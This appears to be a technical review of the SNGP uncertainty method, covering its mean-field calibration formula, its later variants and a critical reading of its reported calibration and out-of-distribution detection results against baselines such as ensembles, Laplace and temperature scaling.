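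With many classes, each class should have its own precision matrix, because $p_i(1-p_i)$ differs between classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, these matrices would have about a billion entries in total. Liu and colleagues share one matrix among all classes and calculate it from the probability of each example's most likely class. The resulting covariance is a lower bound on the covariances of the separate classes, not an upper bound as they describe it, because the most likely class always has the largest value of $p(1-p)$. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for instance, the values are 0.21, 0.16 and 0.09. The shared matrix therefore has at least as much precision as the matrix for any single class, which makes its variance the same or smaller.

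Practical settings also depart from the Bayesian derivation. In their 2020 experiments, Liu and colleagues set the penalty on the output weights to zero but used 0.001 in place of τ in the precision matrix, so the two calculations assumed different priors. They also used a moving average over batches instead of a sum, and kept doing so for large tasks such as ImageNet in 2022. A moving average estimates the contribution of a typical batch, which is much smaller than the total for all batches, so the variances are on a different scale. These choices affect the absolute size of the variance more than the ranking of inputs by variance, so the scale has to be set separately to produce good probabilities.

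### From a variance to a probability

SNGP now has a mean and a variance for each logit, and the prediction should be the average softmax output over that distribution. This average has no closed form, so one option is to draw random logits from the distribution, apply the softmax to each draw and average the results. Unlike MC dropout, this needs only one pass through the backbone, because the randomness enters after the features are computed. The 2020 experiments used ten draws, which give a noisy average. For a two-class problem in which the logit has mean 4 and variance 10, the standard error is about 0.08.

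The alternative is the mean-field formula, which Liu and colleagues used for their 2022 results after finding that the two approaches performed similarly:

$$p(x) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{g(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,v(x)}}\right)$$

The constant π/8 comes from the two-class case, in which the sigmoid converts a single logit into a probability. The sigmoid closely resembles the cumulative normal distribution, whose average over a Gaussian has an exact formula. Stretching the cumulative normal so that both curves have the same slope at zero gives π/8. With more than two classes, the formula that uses π/8 is a convenient approximation without the same derivation.

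For a two-class logit of 4, the results are as follows:

| Variance | Divisor | Adjusted logit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 1.80 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 4.54 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

With a variance of 50, most random logits are so far from zero that the sigmoid gives nearly 1 or nearly 0. The average output is therefore roughly the share of logits above zero, which is 71%.

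When all classes share one variance, the formula divides every logit by the same number. The predicted class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change, but the class probabilities move toward uniform as the variance grows. They become almost uniform only if the variance is very large or the logits are close to zero.

The final probability therefore combines distance from the class boundary, which the logits measure, with distance from the training data, which the variance measures. Someone interested only in distance from the training data can use the variance as the uncertainty score. In 2020, Liu and colleagues mapped the uncertainty from both the probabilities and the variance on the two moons dataset, and found that the probability map followed the class boundary more closely than the variance map did. They suggested that the variance might be the better score for detecting unfamiliar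 inputs.

### The kernel amplitude as a temperature

The mean-field formula works like temperature scaling, except that each input has its own temperature, $\sqrt{1 + \pi v(x)/8}$. The amplitude σ² controls how far these temperatures are from 1.

Liu and colleagues recommend choosing the amplitude by minimising log loss on a small held-out set, as Guo and colleagues did for temperature. They advise against estimating it from the training data because a large network overfits that data, which makes the estimate unreliable. The best values ranged from 0.001 for bacterial DNA to 20 for CIFAR-10. Calibration was sensitive to this setting, but OOD detection generally wasn't, because multiplying all variances by a constant doesn't change their order.

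To compare the amplitude with a temperature, take two inputs that both have a two-class logit of 4. One is familiar, with a variance of 1, and the other is unfamiliar, with a variance of 10. Suppose the held-out data shows that the network is overconfident, and a larger amplitude multiplies both variances by five:

| Adjustment | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain sigmoid) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
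| Mean-field, original variances | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Mean-field, variances multiplied by 5 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Temperature of 1.72 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The temperature of 1.72 gives the same confidence as the larger amplitude on the familiar input, but leaves the prediction on the unfamiliar input far too confident. The held-out data contains only familiar inputs, so it can't be used to fit the uncertainty on unfamiliar ones with either method. When the amplitude is adjusted, the uncertainty on the unfamiliar input depends on the ratio between the two variances, which comes from the features and the precision matrix.

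The example assumes that the amplitude multiplies every variance equally, as Liu and colleagues do in their discussion. In their equations, however, σ is part of the cosine features, so raising σ² affects the variance just as dividing the prior's share of the precision by the same factor would. The variance therefore grows in proportion to σ² far from the data but hardly at all where the training examples have contributed most of the precision, and a larger amplitude widens the gap in variance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

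Part of any improvement in SNGP's calibration could come from fitting one number on held-out data, which temperature scaling also does for an ordinary network.

### Where the layer breaks down

The random-feature approximation uses cosines, which repeat, so it does not fade to zero with distance as the RBF kernel does. Liu and colleagues compared the approximation with an exact GP on a one-dimensional regression problem with two clusters of training points. The approximate variance was correctly low near the clusters and high elsewhere, but both the mean and the variance showed periodic ripples that the exact GP did not have. With 1,024 random frequencies, the ripples are usually small because the cosines of a distant input almost never all line up with those of a training example. However, the ripples still make the logits of a distant input fluctuate around zero instead of settling there.

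Because the number of features is fixed, more training data can also lower the variance in places where none of the data lies. An exact GP returns to its prior variance far from the data, but the approximation has only 1,024 weights per class, and enough varied training data can determine all of them. If every direction had a precision of 100, an input with features of length 1 would have a variance of 0.01 wherever it was. This extreme case may be rare, because real training features tend to cluster by class and leave many directions unconstrained, and confident predictions add little precision.

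Like the last-layer Laplace baseline, SNGP treats the backbone's features as certain. Two backbones trained from different random starting weights may produce different features for an unusual image, but SNGP has only one backbone, so it can't capture this variation. Liu and colleagues recommend an ensemble of SNGP networks when there is enough compute, because its members have different features.

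*Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Lorsung, 2021) examines a related problem in neural linear models, which train a network in the usual way and then apply Bayesian linear regression to its last features. These models can be far too confident in gaps between regions of training data. Ordinary training does not encourage features that vary inside a gap, and without them the regression's uncertainty does not increase there. Lorsung's remedy adds several temporary outputs during training, which must fit the data but extrapolate differently, and discards them afterwards. SNGP may suffer less from this problem because it has fixed cosines and spectral normalisation between the raw input and the output weights, but its posterior is also restricted to the last layer.

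The variance also reflects only the input information that the backbone preserves. If feature collapse maps two different images to nearly the same representation, their cosine features and variances are nearly identical too, and no choice of kernel, amplitude or number of features can reliably separate them.

### Variants of the design

Several later methods keep a distance-preserving backbone but change the output layer. In 2021, Joost van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), which uses a variational GP instead of random cosines and a Laplace approximation. A variational GP summarises the training data with a small set of inducing points, which are learned reference locations in feature space. The matrix that requires the most computation then has one row per inducing point instead of one per training example. DUE avoids the periodic ripples because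 it keeps the actual RBF kernel, but its predictions depend on where the inducing points end up.

On the regression problem above, the variational GP that Liu and colleagues tested predicted a negative mean in regions without data, where the exact GP's mean returned to zero. They noted that newer variational methods might fix this, and did not present it as evidence that SNGP is better. Their more practical objection is that such methods need too much computation for tasks with many classes, such as ImageNet.

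Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), which Jishnu Mukhoti and colleagues introduced the same year, doesn't use a GP. It trains an ordinary softmax classifier with spectral normalisation and then fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class. If a new input's features have low density under these distributions, this indicates high epistemic uncertainty. The density estimate is easy to add after training and requires no kernel or amplitude. But it doesn't affect the class probabilities, so DDU can flag an unfamiliar input without making the prediction any less confident.

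Heteroscedastic SNGP, which Vincent Fortuin and colleagues published in 2022, adds a model of label noise. "Heteroscedastic" means that the amount of noise varies with the input. A blurred photograph, for instance, may deserve more noise than a sharp one. The logit for class c becomes

$$u_c(x) = \phi(x)^\top \beta_c + d_c(x)\,\kappa_c + v_c(x)^\top \gamma$$

The first term is SNGP's usual logit. In the second, $\kappa_c$ is random noise specific to the class, and the network predicts its size, $d_c(x)$, from the features. The third combines R random numbers, γ, that all classes share, using weights $v_c(x)$ that also depend on the input. This allows the logits of classes that people often confuse, such as two similar dog breeds, to vary together. Predicting a full covariance matrix for 1,000 classes would take about a million numbers per input, but with R = 10 this structure needs only 11,000.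 The model represents epistemic uncertainty, in $\beta_c$, separately from aleatoric uncertainty, in the added noise.

Fortuin and colleagues also divided the logits by a temperature T, kept fixed during training and prediction. El-Bachir, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Process for Dynamic Aperture Prediction*, removed the need to choose T. Dividing every logit by T is equivalent to dividing the variances of $\beta_c$, $\kappa_c$ and γ by T², so a model that learns these variances doesn't need a separate temperature. Their model learns one variance for the output weights of each class, one for the noise of each class and one for each shared noise term.

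The method maximises the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over random draws of the weights and noise. A second optimisation then finds the most probable weights and noise, and a Laplace approximation estimates their spread. Only the network architecture and the spectral-norm bound still need manual tuning. El-Bachir and colleagues used the method to predict which particles stay on stable paths in simulations of the Large Hadron Collider, training on about 1.07 million particles.

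This approach uses the training data to estimate what Liu and colleagues advised fitting on held-out data. The marginal likelihood partly protects against overfitting because it averages over many possible weights, but the same optimisation also trains the whole backbone without averaging over its weights. The calculation also uses one set of noise values for the entire dataset and fits a posterior to them. The noise values therefore behave like additional uncertain weights, and more data can reduce their spread. This weakens the separation between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in the original heteroscedastic design. El-Bachir and colleagues aim to estimate total uncertainty and don't claim to separate the two.

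### Closed-form predictions without the softmax

Both heteroscedastic versions still average the softmax over random draws. Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, avoid this by replacing the softmax itself. The softmax applies the exponential function to each logit and then divides by the total. Their method replaces the exponential with either the sigmoid or the cumulative normal distribution Φ, and keeps the division. With Φ, the average for a single logit of mean $\mu_c$ and variance $v_c$ has an exact formula, which gives

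$$p_c \approx \frac{\Phi\bigl(\mu_c / \sqrt{1 + v_c}\bigr)}{\sum_j \Phi\bigl(\mu_j / \sqrt{1 + v_j}\bigr)}$$

The sigmoid version has the same form, with each variance multiplied by π/8. For three classes with mean logits of 2, −1 and −2, it gives probabilities of 0.69, 0.21 and 0.09 when the variances are zero, and 0.51, 0.28 and 0.21 when each logit has a variance of 10. As the variances grow further, every sigmoid approaches 0.5, so the prediction approaches uniform.

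The formula for Φ is approximate because it divides the average of one class by the average of the total, whereas the correct prediction averages the ratio. The two are equal if the total is the same for every random draw, and Mucsányi and colleagues proved that the error shrinks as the variance of the total shrinks. The sigmoid version has a second error from the approximation behind π/8, which they showed doesn't contribute more as the number of classes grows.

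The method also changes training. Each sigmoid or Φ output is between 0 and 1, so the network can learn each class as a separate yes-or-no question, using binary cross-entropy. For SNGP, this trains the mean logits, and the precision matrix is computed afterwards as before. An existing softmax network would need retraining to use this method, whereas the mean-field formula works on it directly.

Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty requires the whole distribution of possible class probabilities rather than only the average prediction, which usually means more sampling. Mucsányi and colleagues approximate this distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one. They choose its parameters to match the means and, approximately, the spread of the outputs. The usual uncertainty measures then have exact formulas.

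The calculation uses only the mean and variance of each logit, so the computation it needs grows linearly with the number of classes. Sampling from a full covariance matrix requires a decomposition whose computation grows with the cube of that number, although SNGP with one shared variance and independent classes doesn't need this step. Because the new formulas ignore covariances, they cannot represent the correlations between classes that the shared noise in heteroscedastic SNGP was meant to capture.

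## SNGP's calibration results in its authors' experiments

Liu and colleagues, who designed SNGP, first measured its calibration in 2020 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the chatbot task CLINC. In 2022, they repeated the CIFAR experiments with a revised procedure and added ImageNet and bacterial DNA. All results are averages over ten random seeds. SNGP had a lower ECE than a plain network on every task, but neither set of experiments shows how much of this improvement temperature scaling could have matched.

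### Tasks and baselines

The CIFAR models were Wide ResNets, residual networks with 28 unusually wide layers, and the ImageNet models were residual networks with 50 layers. The researchers tested them on the ordinary test images and on copies corrupted in 15 ways, such as blur and pixelation, at five levels of severity. Accuracy drops on the corrupted copies, and a well-calibrated network's confidence should drop with it.

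CLINC contains requests to a chatbot that offers 150 services, along with 1,500 requests that none of the services can handle. The classifier, BERT, should recognise these out-of-scope requests so that the chatbot can decline them. In the DNA task, a small convolutional network assigns sequences to 10 classes of bacteria, and sequences from 60 other classes serve as OOD inputs. The classes are split by year of discovery, because a deployed classifier will receive sequences from species that nobody had described when it was trained. Such sequences can make up 60% to 80% of real data.

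The main baselines were a plain network, MC dropout with ten passes and a deep ensemble of ten networks (five for DNA). The 2022 results for the plain network, SNGP and the ensemble were as follows:

| Test data | ECE, plain | ECE, SNGP | ECE, ensemble | Log loss, plain | Log loss, SNGP | Log loss, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 0.028 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.183 | 0.149 | 0.124 |
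| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.153 | 0.099 | 0.092 | 1.042 | 0.745 | 0.768 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 0.107 | 0.030 | 0.041 | 0.941 | 0.761 | 0.674 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 0.258 | 0.060 | 0.146 | 2.663 | 1.919 | 2.078 |
| ImageNet, clean | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.939 | 0.93 | 0.857 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 0.103 | 0.045 | 0.047 | 3.21 | 3.03 | 2.82 |
| CLINC | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 3.559 | 1.218 | 1.062 |
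| Bacterial DNA | 0.049 | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.487 | 0.417 | 0.373 |

SNGP improved on the plain network in every row. The largest gain was on corrupted CIFAR-100, where its ECE was less than a quarter of the plain network's and less than half of the ensemble's.

SNGP had lower ECE than the ensemble on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, though its lead on corrupted ImageNet was well within the variation between seeds. The ensemble had lower log loss in six of the eight rows, all except those for the two corrupted CIFAR sets. Log loss depends on how well a model separates the classes as well as on its calibration, and ensembles improve that separation more than SNGP does, which mostly leaves it unchanged.

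On clean ImageNet, SNGP cut the ECE by more than half but barely changed the log loss. These results are consistent, because small calibration errors add little to the log loss. For example, if a network is right 76% of the time in a two-class problem but its confidence is 79%, correcting the confidence to 76% lowers the expected log loss by only about 0.003.

The CLINC log losses are not comparable with the others. The plain network classified 96.5% of the in-scope requests correctly, so a log loss of 3.559 on those requests alone would require an average log loss of about 100 on the misclassified ones. The score evidently includes the out-of-scope requests, as Liu and colleagues' description of the test data also suggests. None of the 150 service labels is correct for these requests, and neither version explains which label was taken as true when calculating the score.

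The 2020 results were similar for ECE, except that the ensemble did slightly better than SNGP on clean CIFAR-100 (0.021 against 0.025). SNGP did better on the corrupted images (0.117 against 0.138). The plain network had an ECE of 0.085 on clean images and 0.239 on corrupted ones.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

In 2022, the OOD score for images was one minus the network's confidence. The AUROC values were:

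| Trained on | OOD inputs | Plain | SNGP | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.946 | 0.960 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.902 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.799 | 0.846 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.814 |
| CLINC | Out-of-scope requests | 0.897 | 0.969 | 0.964 |
| Bacterial DNA | 60 other classes | 0.640 | 0.672 | 0.671 |

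SNGP was better than the ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images when they were house numbers, which look nothing like the training photographs. The ensemble was better when the images came from the other CIFAR collection, whose pictures are similar to the training photographs in style and content. This fits the theory, since distance from the training data is most informative when it is large. The DNA result is an improvement, but an AUROC of 0.672 is still too low for a system in which most sequences may be unfamiliar.

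A method could detect out-of-distribution inputs well and still be poorly calibrated. IsoMax+, which trains a network to place each input near a reference point for its class, scored 0.918 at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, higher than the ensemble. But its ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.525 because its confidence was far too low.

The choice of uncertainty score affects the comparison as well. In 2020, Liu and colleagues used the Dempster–Shafer score, which depends on the absolute size of the K logits:

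$$u(x) = \frac{K}{K + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

Logits of 4, 0 and 0 give the same softmax probabilities as logits of 0, −4 and −4, with 0.965 for the top class, but the Dempster–Shafer uncertainty is 0.05 for the first set and 0.74 for the second. The Dempster–Shafer measure suits SNGP, whose logits shrink toward zero far from the data, and the researchers chose it because it worked better for distance-aware models.

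The 2022 appendix compares the two scores. With house numbers as the OOD data for CIFAR-10, switching to Dempster–Shafer raised SNGP from 0.960 to 0.982 and the plain network from 0.946 to 0.954, so SNGP's lead doubled. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD data for CIFAR-100, the same switch lowered SNGP from 0.798 to 0.784 and raised the plain network to 0.804, which put the plain network ahead.

A third score, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for the spread of the features in each direction. On CIFAR-100 with house numbers, it achieved 0.533 with SNGP's features, close to guessing, and 0.764 with the plain network's. SNGP's low result is surprising because one would expect this score to work well on a backbone that preserves distances.

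Liu and colleagues suggest that GP models keep background features that confuse this score. Their ablations suggest that the output layer is the cause. A network with the GP layer but no spectral normalisation did almost as badly (0.550), while one with normalisation and an ordinary output layer reached 0.752. Correcting the distance by subtracting the distance to the training data as a whole raised SNGP's score to 0.712, still below the plain network's 0.755.

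The 2020 figures for OOD detection on images are areas under the precision–recall curve. These depend on the proportion of OOD images in the test, so they can't be compared with the AUROC values. In distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers, SNGP scored 0.990, the ensemble 0.964 and the plain network 0.781.

### Which part earns the gain

Both versions include networks with only one of SNGP's two components. Their ECE values show different patterns:

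| Test data | Year | Plain | Normalisation only | GP layer only | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 2020 | 0.153 | 0.178 | 0.175 | 0.090 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 2022 | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 2020 | 0.239 | 0.272 | 0.166 | 0.117 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 2022 | 0.258 | 0.268 | 0.059 | 0.060 |
| ImageNet, clean | 2022 | 0.032 | 0.079 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
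| CLINC | both | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.075 | 0.014 |
| Bacterial DNA | 2022 | 0.049 | 0.025 | 0.041 | 0.019 |

In the 2020 experiments on corrupted CIFAR-10, each of SNGP's two components alone made calibration worse than the plain network's, but together they made it much better. Log loss followed the same pattern, at 1.059 for the plain network, 1.306 and 1.380 for the single components, and 0.935 for SNGP. These results strongly supported the idea that a distance-aware output layer is useful only on top of features that preserve distances.

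In the 2022 results, the GP layer alone did as well as SNGP on both CIFAR datasets. The difference on corrupted CIFAR-10 disappeared because the GP layer alone improved its ECE from 0.175 in 2020 to 0.100 in 2022, while SNGP's did not improve (0.090 in 2020, 0.099 in 2022). On ImageNet, too, most of the gain came from the GP layer, and normalisation alone more than doubled the ECE on clean images.

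CLINC appears to be the exception, since removing normalisation raised the ECE from 0.014 to 0.075 and the log loss from 1.218 to 3.594. But the single-model results for CLINC in 2022 are identical to those from 2020, including the margins of error, so they almost certainly come from the original runs and can't show whether normalisation still matters on text under the revised procedure. The effect is also surprisingly large, given that the researchers normalised only one dense layer of BERT.

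In the DNA results, which are new, normalisation contributed more than the GP layer. The theory doesn't explain this either, because the distance-preservation theorem doesn't apply to a network without residual blocks, and this one has only a convolutional layer, a pooling layer and a dense layer. Normalisation also raised accuracy by about one percentage point, which suggests that it reduced overfitting, as ordinary regularisation does.

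The GP layer's variance probably had little effect on the DNA probabilities. The chosen kernel amplitude was 0.001. With a prior precision of 1, as in the 2022 appendix's formulas, the variance can't rise much above 0.001, so the mean-field formula divides the logits by a number between 1 and about 1.0002. Any contribution the GP layer made to calibration on this task must have come from its bounded cosine features and the way they changed training.

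### What changed between the two versions

The appendices list several changes that could explain why the GP layer improved on its own:

| Setting for CIFAR | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision matrix | Moving average over batches | Exact sum over the training data |
| Average over the logits' distribution | Ten random draws | Mean-field formula |
| Kernel amplitude | Fixed at 1 | Tuned on held-out log loss |
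| Input to the cosine features | Random projection to 128 dimensions | Projection optional |
| OOD score | Dempster–Shafer | One minus confidence |

The first and third changes are the most likely causes, because both affect the scale of the variance. With a fixed amplitude and a moving average, nothing ensured that this scale suited the logits. Normalisation changes the features, so it might have accidentally moved the variance closer to a suitable scale on CIFAR. Tuning the amplitude can adjust the scale directly.

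Some outside evidence about the precision matrix comes from *DUE and SNGP* (2022), the code repository for the DUE method, which includes a separate implementation of SNGP. This implementation offers only the exact calculation, which is described in the documentation as simpler and better than the moving average, with no indication of how much better. Liu and colleagues found that the mean-field formula performed about as well as random draws and that the projection made little difference. The choice of OOD score doesn't affect ECE. But neither version reports results with only the precision matrix or only the amplitude changed.

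The plain network's ECE on clean CIFAR-100 rose from 0.085 to 0.107 and the ensemble's from 0.021 to 0.041. Neither has a GP layer, so something outside SNGP also changed. SNGP's ECE rose only from 0.025 to 0.030, so it leads the ensemble on this test in 2022 because the ensemble got worse.

### The missing temperature-scaled baseline

SNGP's amplitude works much like a temperature, and in 2022 the researchers tuned it to minimise log loss on held-out data. They don't describe a similar step for the plain network, and neither version of the paper lists a temperature-scaled network among its baselines. An ECE of 0.107 on clean CIFAR-100 is also typical of a network without temperature scaling.

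The evaluation omitted temperature scaling, although it followed an earlier Google benchmark that included it. The documentation for that benchmark's code, *uq benchmark 2019*, lists temperature scaling alongside the plain network, dropout and ensembles.

A fitted temperature might have closed the gap on clean images, since Guo and colleagues used one to bring the ECE of a different network on CIFAR-100 well below SNGP's 3.0%. The gain on corrupted images is harder to attribute, because a temperature fitted on clean images also lowers confidence on corrupted ones but doesn't account for how damaged each image is. The improvement in OOD detection is the least likely of the three to come from the tuning, because using one temperature for all inputs usually changes their ranking only a little.

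The 2020 results are evidence that the tuning isn't the whole explanation. SNGP had no tuned amplitude then, and its ECE on CIFAR-100 was still less than a third of the plain network's on clean images and about half on corrupted ones. But the moving average had two settings that affect the scale of the variance, and the researchers recommended small experiments on the data to check them.

Another 2022 result suggests that the tuning matters a good deal. DUQ-GP combines the same GP layer with DUQ's gradient penalty instead of spectral normalisation. On CIFAR-100, its ECE was 0.112 on clean images and 0.269 on corrupted ones, slightly worse than the plain network, while the GP layer without any penalty had ECEs of 0.034 and 0.059. Either the gradient penalty cancelled the whole benefit of the GP layer or the variance had the wrong scale. The list of tuned amplitudes has no separate entry for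 DUQ-GP.

SNGP's training on CLINC was also shorter, at 40 epochs (passes through the data) compared with 150 for what the appendix calls the original BERT model. If the plain baseline used the longer schedule, the extra training may have caused some of its overconfidence.

### SNGP with dropout, ensembles and AugMix

SNGP changes a single network, so it can be combined with methods that average several predictions or alter the training data. Liu and colleagues tried MC dropout, ensembles of ten SNGPs, and AugMix, which trains a network on randomly altered mixtures of each image. The CIFAR-100 results were:

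| Added method | Plain, clean ECE | SNGP, clean ECE | Plain, corrupted ECE | SNGP, corrupted ECE | Plain, AUROC | SNGP, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.107 | 0.030 | 0.258 | 0.060 | 0.799 | 0.846 |
| MC dropout | 0.031 | 0.128 | 0.136 | 0.116 | 0.800 | 0.840 |
| Ensemble | 0.041 | 0.028 | 0.146 | 0.064 | 0.812 | 0.838 |
| AugMix | 0.082 | 0.042 | 0.131 | 0.064 | 0.814 | 0.870 |

The AUROC columns use house numbers as the OOD data.

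Dropout and ensembling did not improve SNGP on all metrics, although the researchers write that they did. On CIFAR-100, dropout raised the clean ECE from 0.030 to 0.128 and nearly doubled the corrupted ECE, while ensembling left SNGP's ECE about the same and slightly lowered its AUROC. The combinations worked better on CIFAR-10, where the corrupted ECE fell from 0.099 for one SNGP to 0.055 with dropout and 0.042 with an ensemble. An ensemble of plain networks had a corrupted ECE of 0.092.

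On CIFAR-10, a plain network trained with AugMix had an ECE of 0.035 on corrupted images, about a third of SNGP's 0.099 and lower than the SNGP ensemble's. Adding SNGP to AugMix reduced the ECE further, to 0.026. The researchers acknowledge that the test favours AugMix, because the corrupted images resemble the altered ones used in training. This approach is much harder to apply to DNA sequences, because nobody has a comparable set of harmless alterations for them.

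Liu and colleagues also used AugMix to test their explanation of why SNGP works. If augmentation teaches a network to preserve meaningful distances, spectral normalisation should help less when AugMix is used, and they report that it did. The ECE results on CIFAR-100 weakly support this, since normalisation lowered clean ECE from 0.034 to 0.030 without AugMix and left it at 0.042 with AugMix. But normalisation improved AUROC on house numbers more with AugMix (by 0.015) than without it (by 0.011). All of these differences are small compared with the variation between seeds.

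### Why ensembling raised the ECE on ImageNet

On clean ImageNet, an ensemble of ten SNGPs had an ECE of 0.039, three times that of a single SNGP (0.013). But its log loss was 0.851, compared with 0.93 for a single SNGP, and was the lowest of any method tested. Liu and colleagues don't explain the higher ECE, but the likely cause is underconfidence, because averaging the members' predictions tends to lower confidence.

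When members disagree, averaging their probabilities lowers the confidence, because the top probability of the average can never exceed the average of the members' top probabilities. Averaging also tends to raise accuracy, here from 76.1% to 78.1%. If each SNGP were perfectly calibrated, its mean confidence would be 76.1%, and the ensemble's could be no higher, so the ensemble would be underconfident by at least two percentage points. If the ensemble is underconfident at every confidence level, an ECE of 0.039 corresponds to a mean confidence of about 74.2%.

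The same effect helps an overconfident network. The plain network had an accuracy of 76.2% and an ECE of 0.032, so its mean confidence was probably about 79.4%. The ensemble of plain networks had an accuracy of 77.9%, and averaging brought its confidence closer to its accuracy, with an ECE of 0.017.

Averaging the ensemble members' predictions can't make log loss worse than the members' mean log loss, but this isn't guaranteed for ECE. For example, if two members give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their log losses are 0.11 and 1.20, with a mean of 0.65. The averaged probability of 0.6 has a log loss of only 0.51.

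The DNA results fit this explanation. Ensembling raised SNGP's ECE from 0.019 to 0.049 but lowered its log loss from 0.417 to 0.357. It lowered the plain network's ECE from 0.049 to 0.014. The harm from dropout on CIFAR-100 may have the same cause, since dropout also averages several predictions from an already well-calibrated model.

This kind of underconfidence should be easy to correct by fitting one temperature to the averaged prediction or by choosing a smaller kernel amplitude for the members. For CIFAR-100, the researchers used a smaller amplitude in the ensemble (5 instead of 7.5), and its ECE stayed at 0.028. For CIFAR-10, they used a larger one (30 instead of 20), which suggests that the single model was still overconfident. They list no separate ensemble amplitude for ImageNet or DNA, the two tasks on which ensembling made SNGP's ECE clearly worse.

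## SNGP against simpler baselines in later comparisons

Liu and colleagues tuned SNGP themselves and did not compare it with a temperature-scaled network. Other researchers have since tested it against temperature scaling, MC dropout, last-layer Laplace and deep ensembles, with much more mixed results. Most of these researchers either proposed a competing method or used SNGP as one baseline among many, so they had less reason to tune it carefully.

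### Temperature scaling

Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention*, trained small transformers with five blocks on three image datasets and three text datasets. For each dataset, they kept the architecture and training schedule fixed and changed only the treatment of uncertainty. They fitted the temperature on held-out data. The results are averages over five runs:

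| Dataset | ECE, plain | ECE, temperature | ECE, SNGP | Log loss, plain | Log loss, temperature | Log loss, SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.051 | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.317 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.065 | 0.062 | 0.063 | 0.837 | 0.814 | 0.807 |
| House numbers | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.316 | 0.305 | 0.299 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.158 | 0.152 | 0.156 | 1.483 | 1.224 | 1.381 |
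| Hyperpartisan news | 0.120 | 0.114 | 0.122 | 0.538 | 0.527 | 0.511 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.135 | 0.127 | 0.132 | 0.599 | 0.555 | 0.641 |

SNGP had a clearly lower ECE than the temperature-scaled network only on house numbers. Its advantage on Fashion-MNIST was within the variation between runs, and temperature scaling had a slightly lower ECE on the other four datasets. MC dropout had a lower ECE than either method on the newsgroups (0.136) and SST-2 (0.107), but the highest on Hyperpartisan (0.156).

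SNGP had lower log loss than temperature scaling on four of the six datasets. Some of this advantage came from better classification, because SNGP was 0.4 to 3 percentage points more accurate than the plain and temperature-scaled networks on every dataset.

Temperature scaling also produced an oddly small drop in the baseline's ECE on the newsgroups data. It lowered the log loss by 0.26, which usually comes with a large drop in ECE, but ECE fell by only 0.006. The fitted temperature may have been too high, replacing overconfidence with underconfidence of nearly the same size, and ECE doesn't distinguish between the two. A better-calibrated baseline would have been harder for SNGP to match.

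SNGP's largest gains in the original experiments were on corrupted images, but Mahfoozi and colleagues found no such gains. On CIFAR-10 images with 19 types of corruption, the plain network's ECE rose from 0.079 at the mildest level to 0.209 at the most severe, and SNGP's rose from 0.080 to 0.207. SNGP's log loss was slightly lower at the mild levels and slightly higher at the severe ones. Mahfoozi and colleagues did not test the temperature-scaled network on these images.

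The way they used SNGP may explain the difference. Their SNGP made each prediction in a single deterministic pass, and they mention neither the mean-field formula nor a tuned kernel amplitude. Without the formula or random draws, the variance doesn't affect the probabilities, so SNGP differs from a plain network only in its cosine features and any spectral normalisation. They also used transformers, which the distance-preservation theorem doesn't cover.

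### Last-layer Laplace

Last-layer Laplace is a closer relative of SNGP, since both treat only the output weights as uncertain. Mucsányi and colleagues compared the two as part of their work on replacing the softmax, and gave each method a ten-step automated search for its hyperparameters. The log losses were:

| Output function | CIFAR-100, Laplace | CIFAR-100, SNGP | ImageNet, Laplace | ImageNet, SNGP |
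|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.922 | 0.972 | 0.820 | 0.867 |
| Cumulative normal | 0.888 | 0.900 | 0.796 | 0.770 |
| Sigmoid | 0.942 | 1.000 | 0.795 | 0.812 |

The CIFAR-100 models were Wide ResNets and the ImageNet models were small vision transformers. With the usual softmax, Laplace had the lower log loss on both datasets. SNGP had the lower log loss only on ImageNet, when the cumulative normal replaced the softmax.

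The choice of output function mattered more than the choice between SNGP and Laplace. Replacing the softmax with the cumulative normal lowered SNGP's log loss on ImageNet by 0.097, about twice the amount by which SNGP trailed Laplace with the softmax. It also raised SNGP's accuracy from 78.9% to 80.7%, so part of the improvement came from more accurate predictions.

Laplace also had the best ECE. With 50-layer residual networks on ImageNet, it had the two lowest values of any combination of method and output function, about 0.010 with the sigmoid and 0.011 with the cumulative normal. The two best combinations on CIFAR-10 also used Laplace. But Mucsányi and colleagues acknowledge that they chose Laplace's hyperparameters by ECE, which gave it an advantage on that measure, so the log losses are the fairer comparison.

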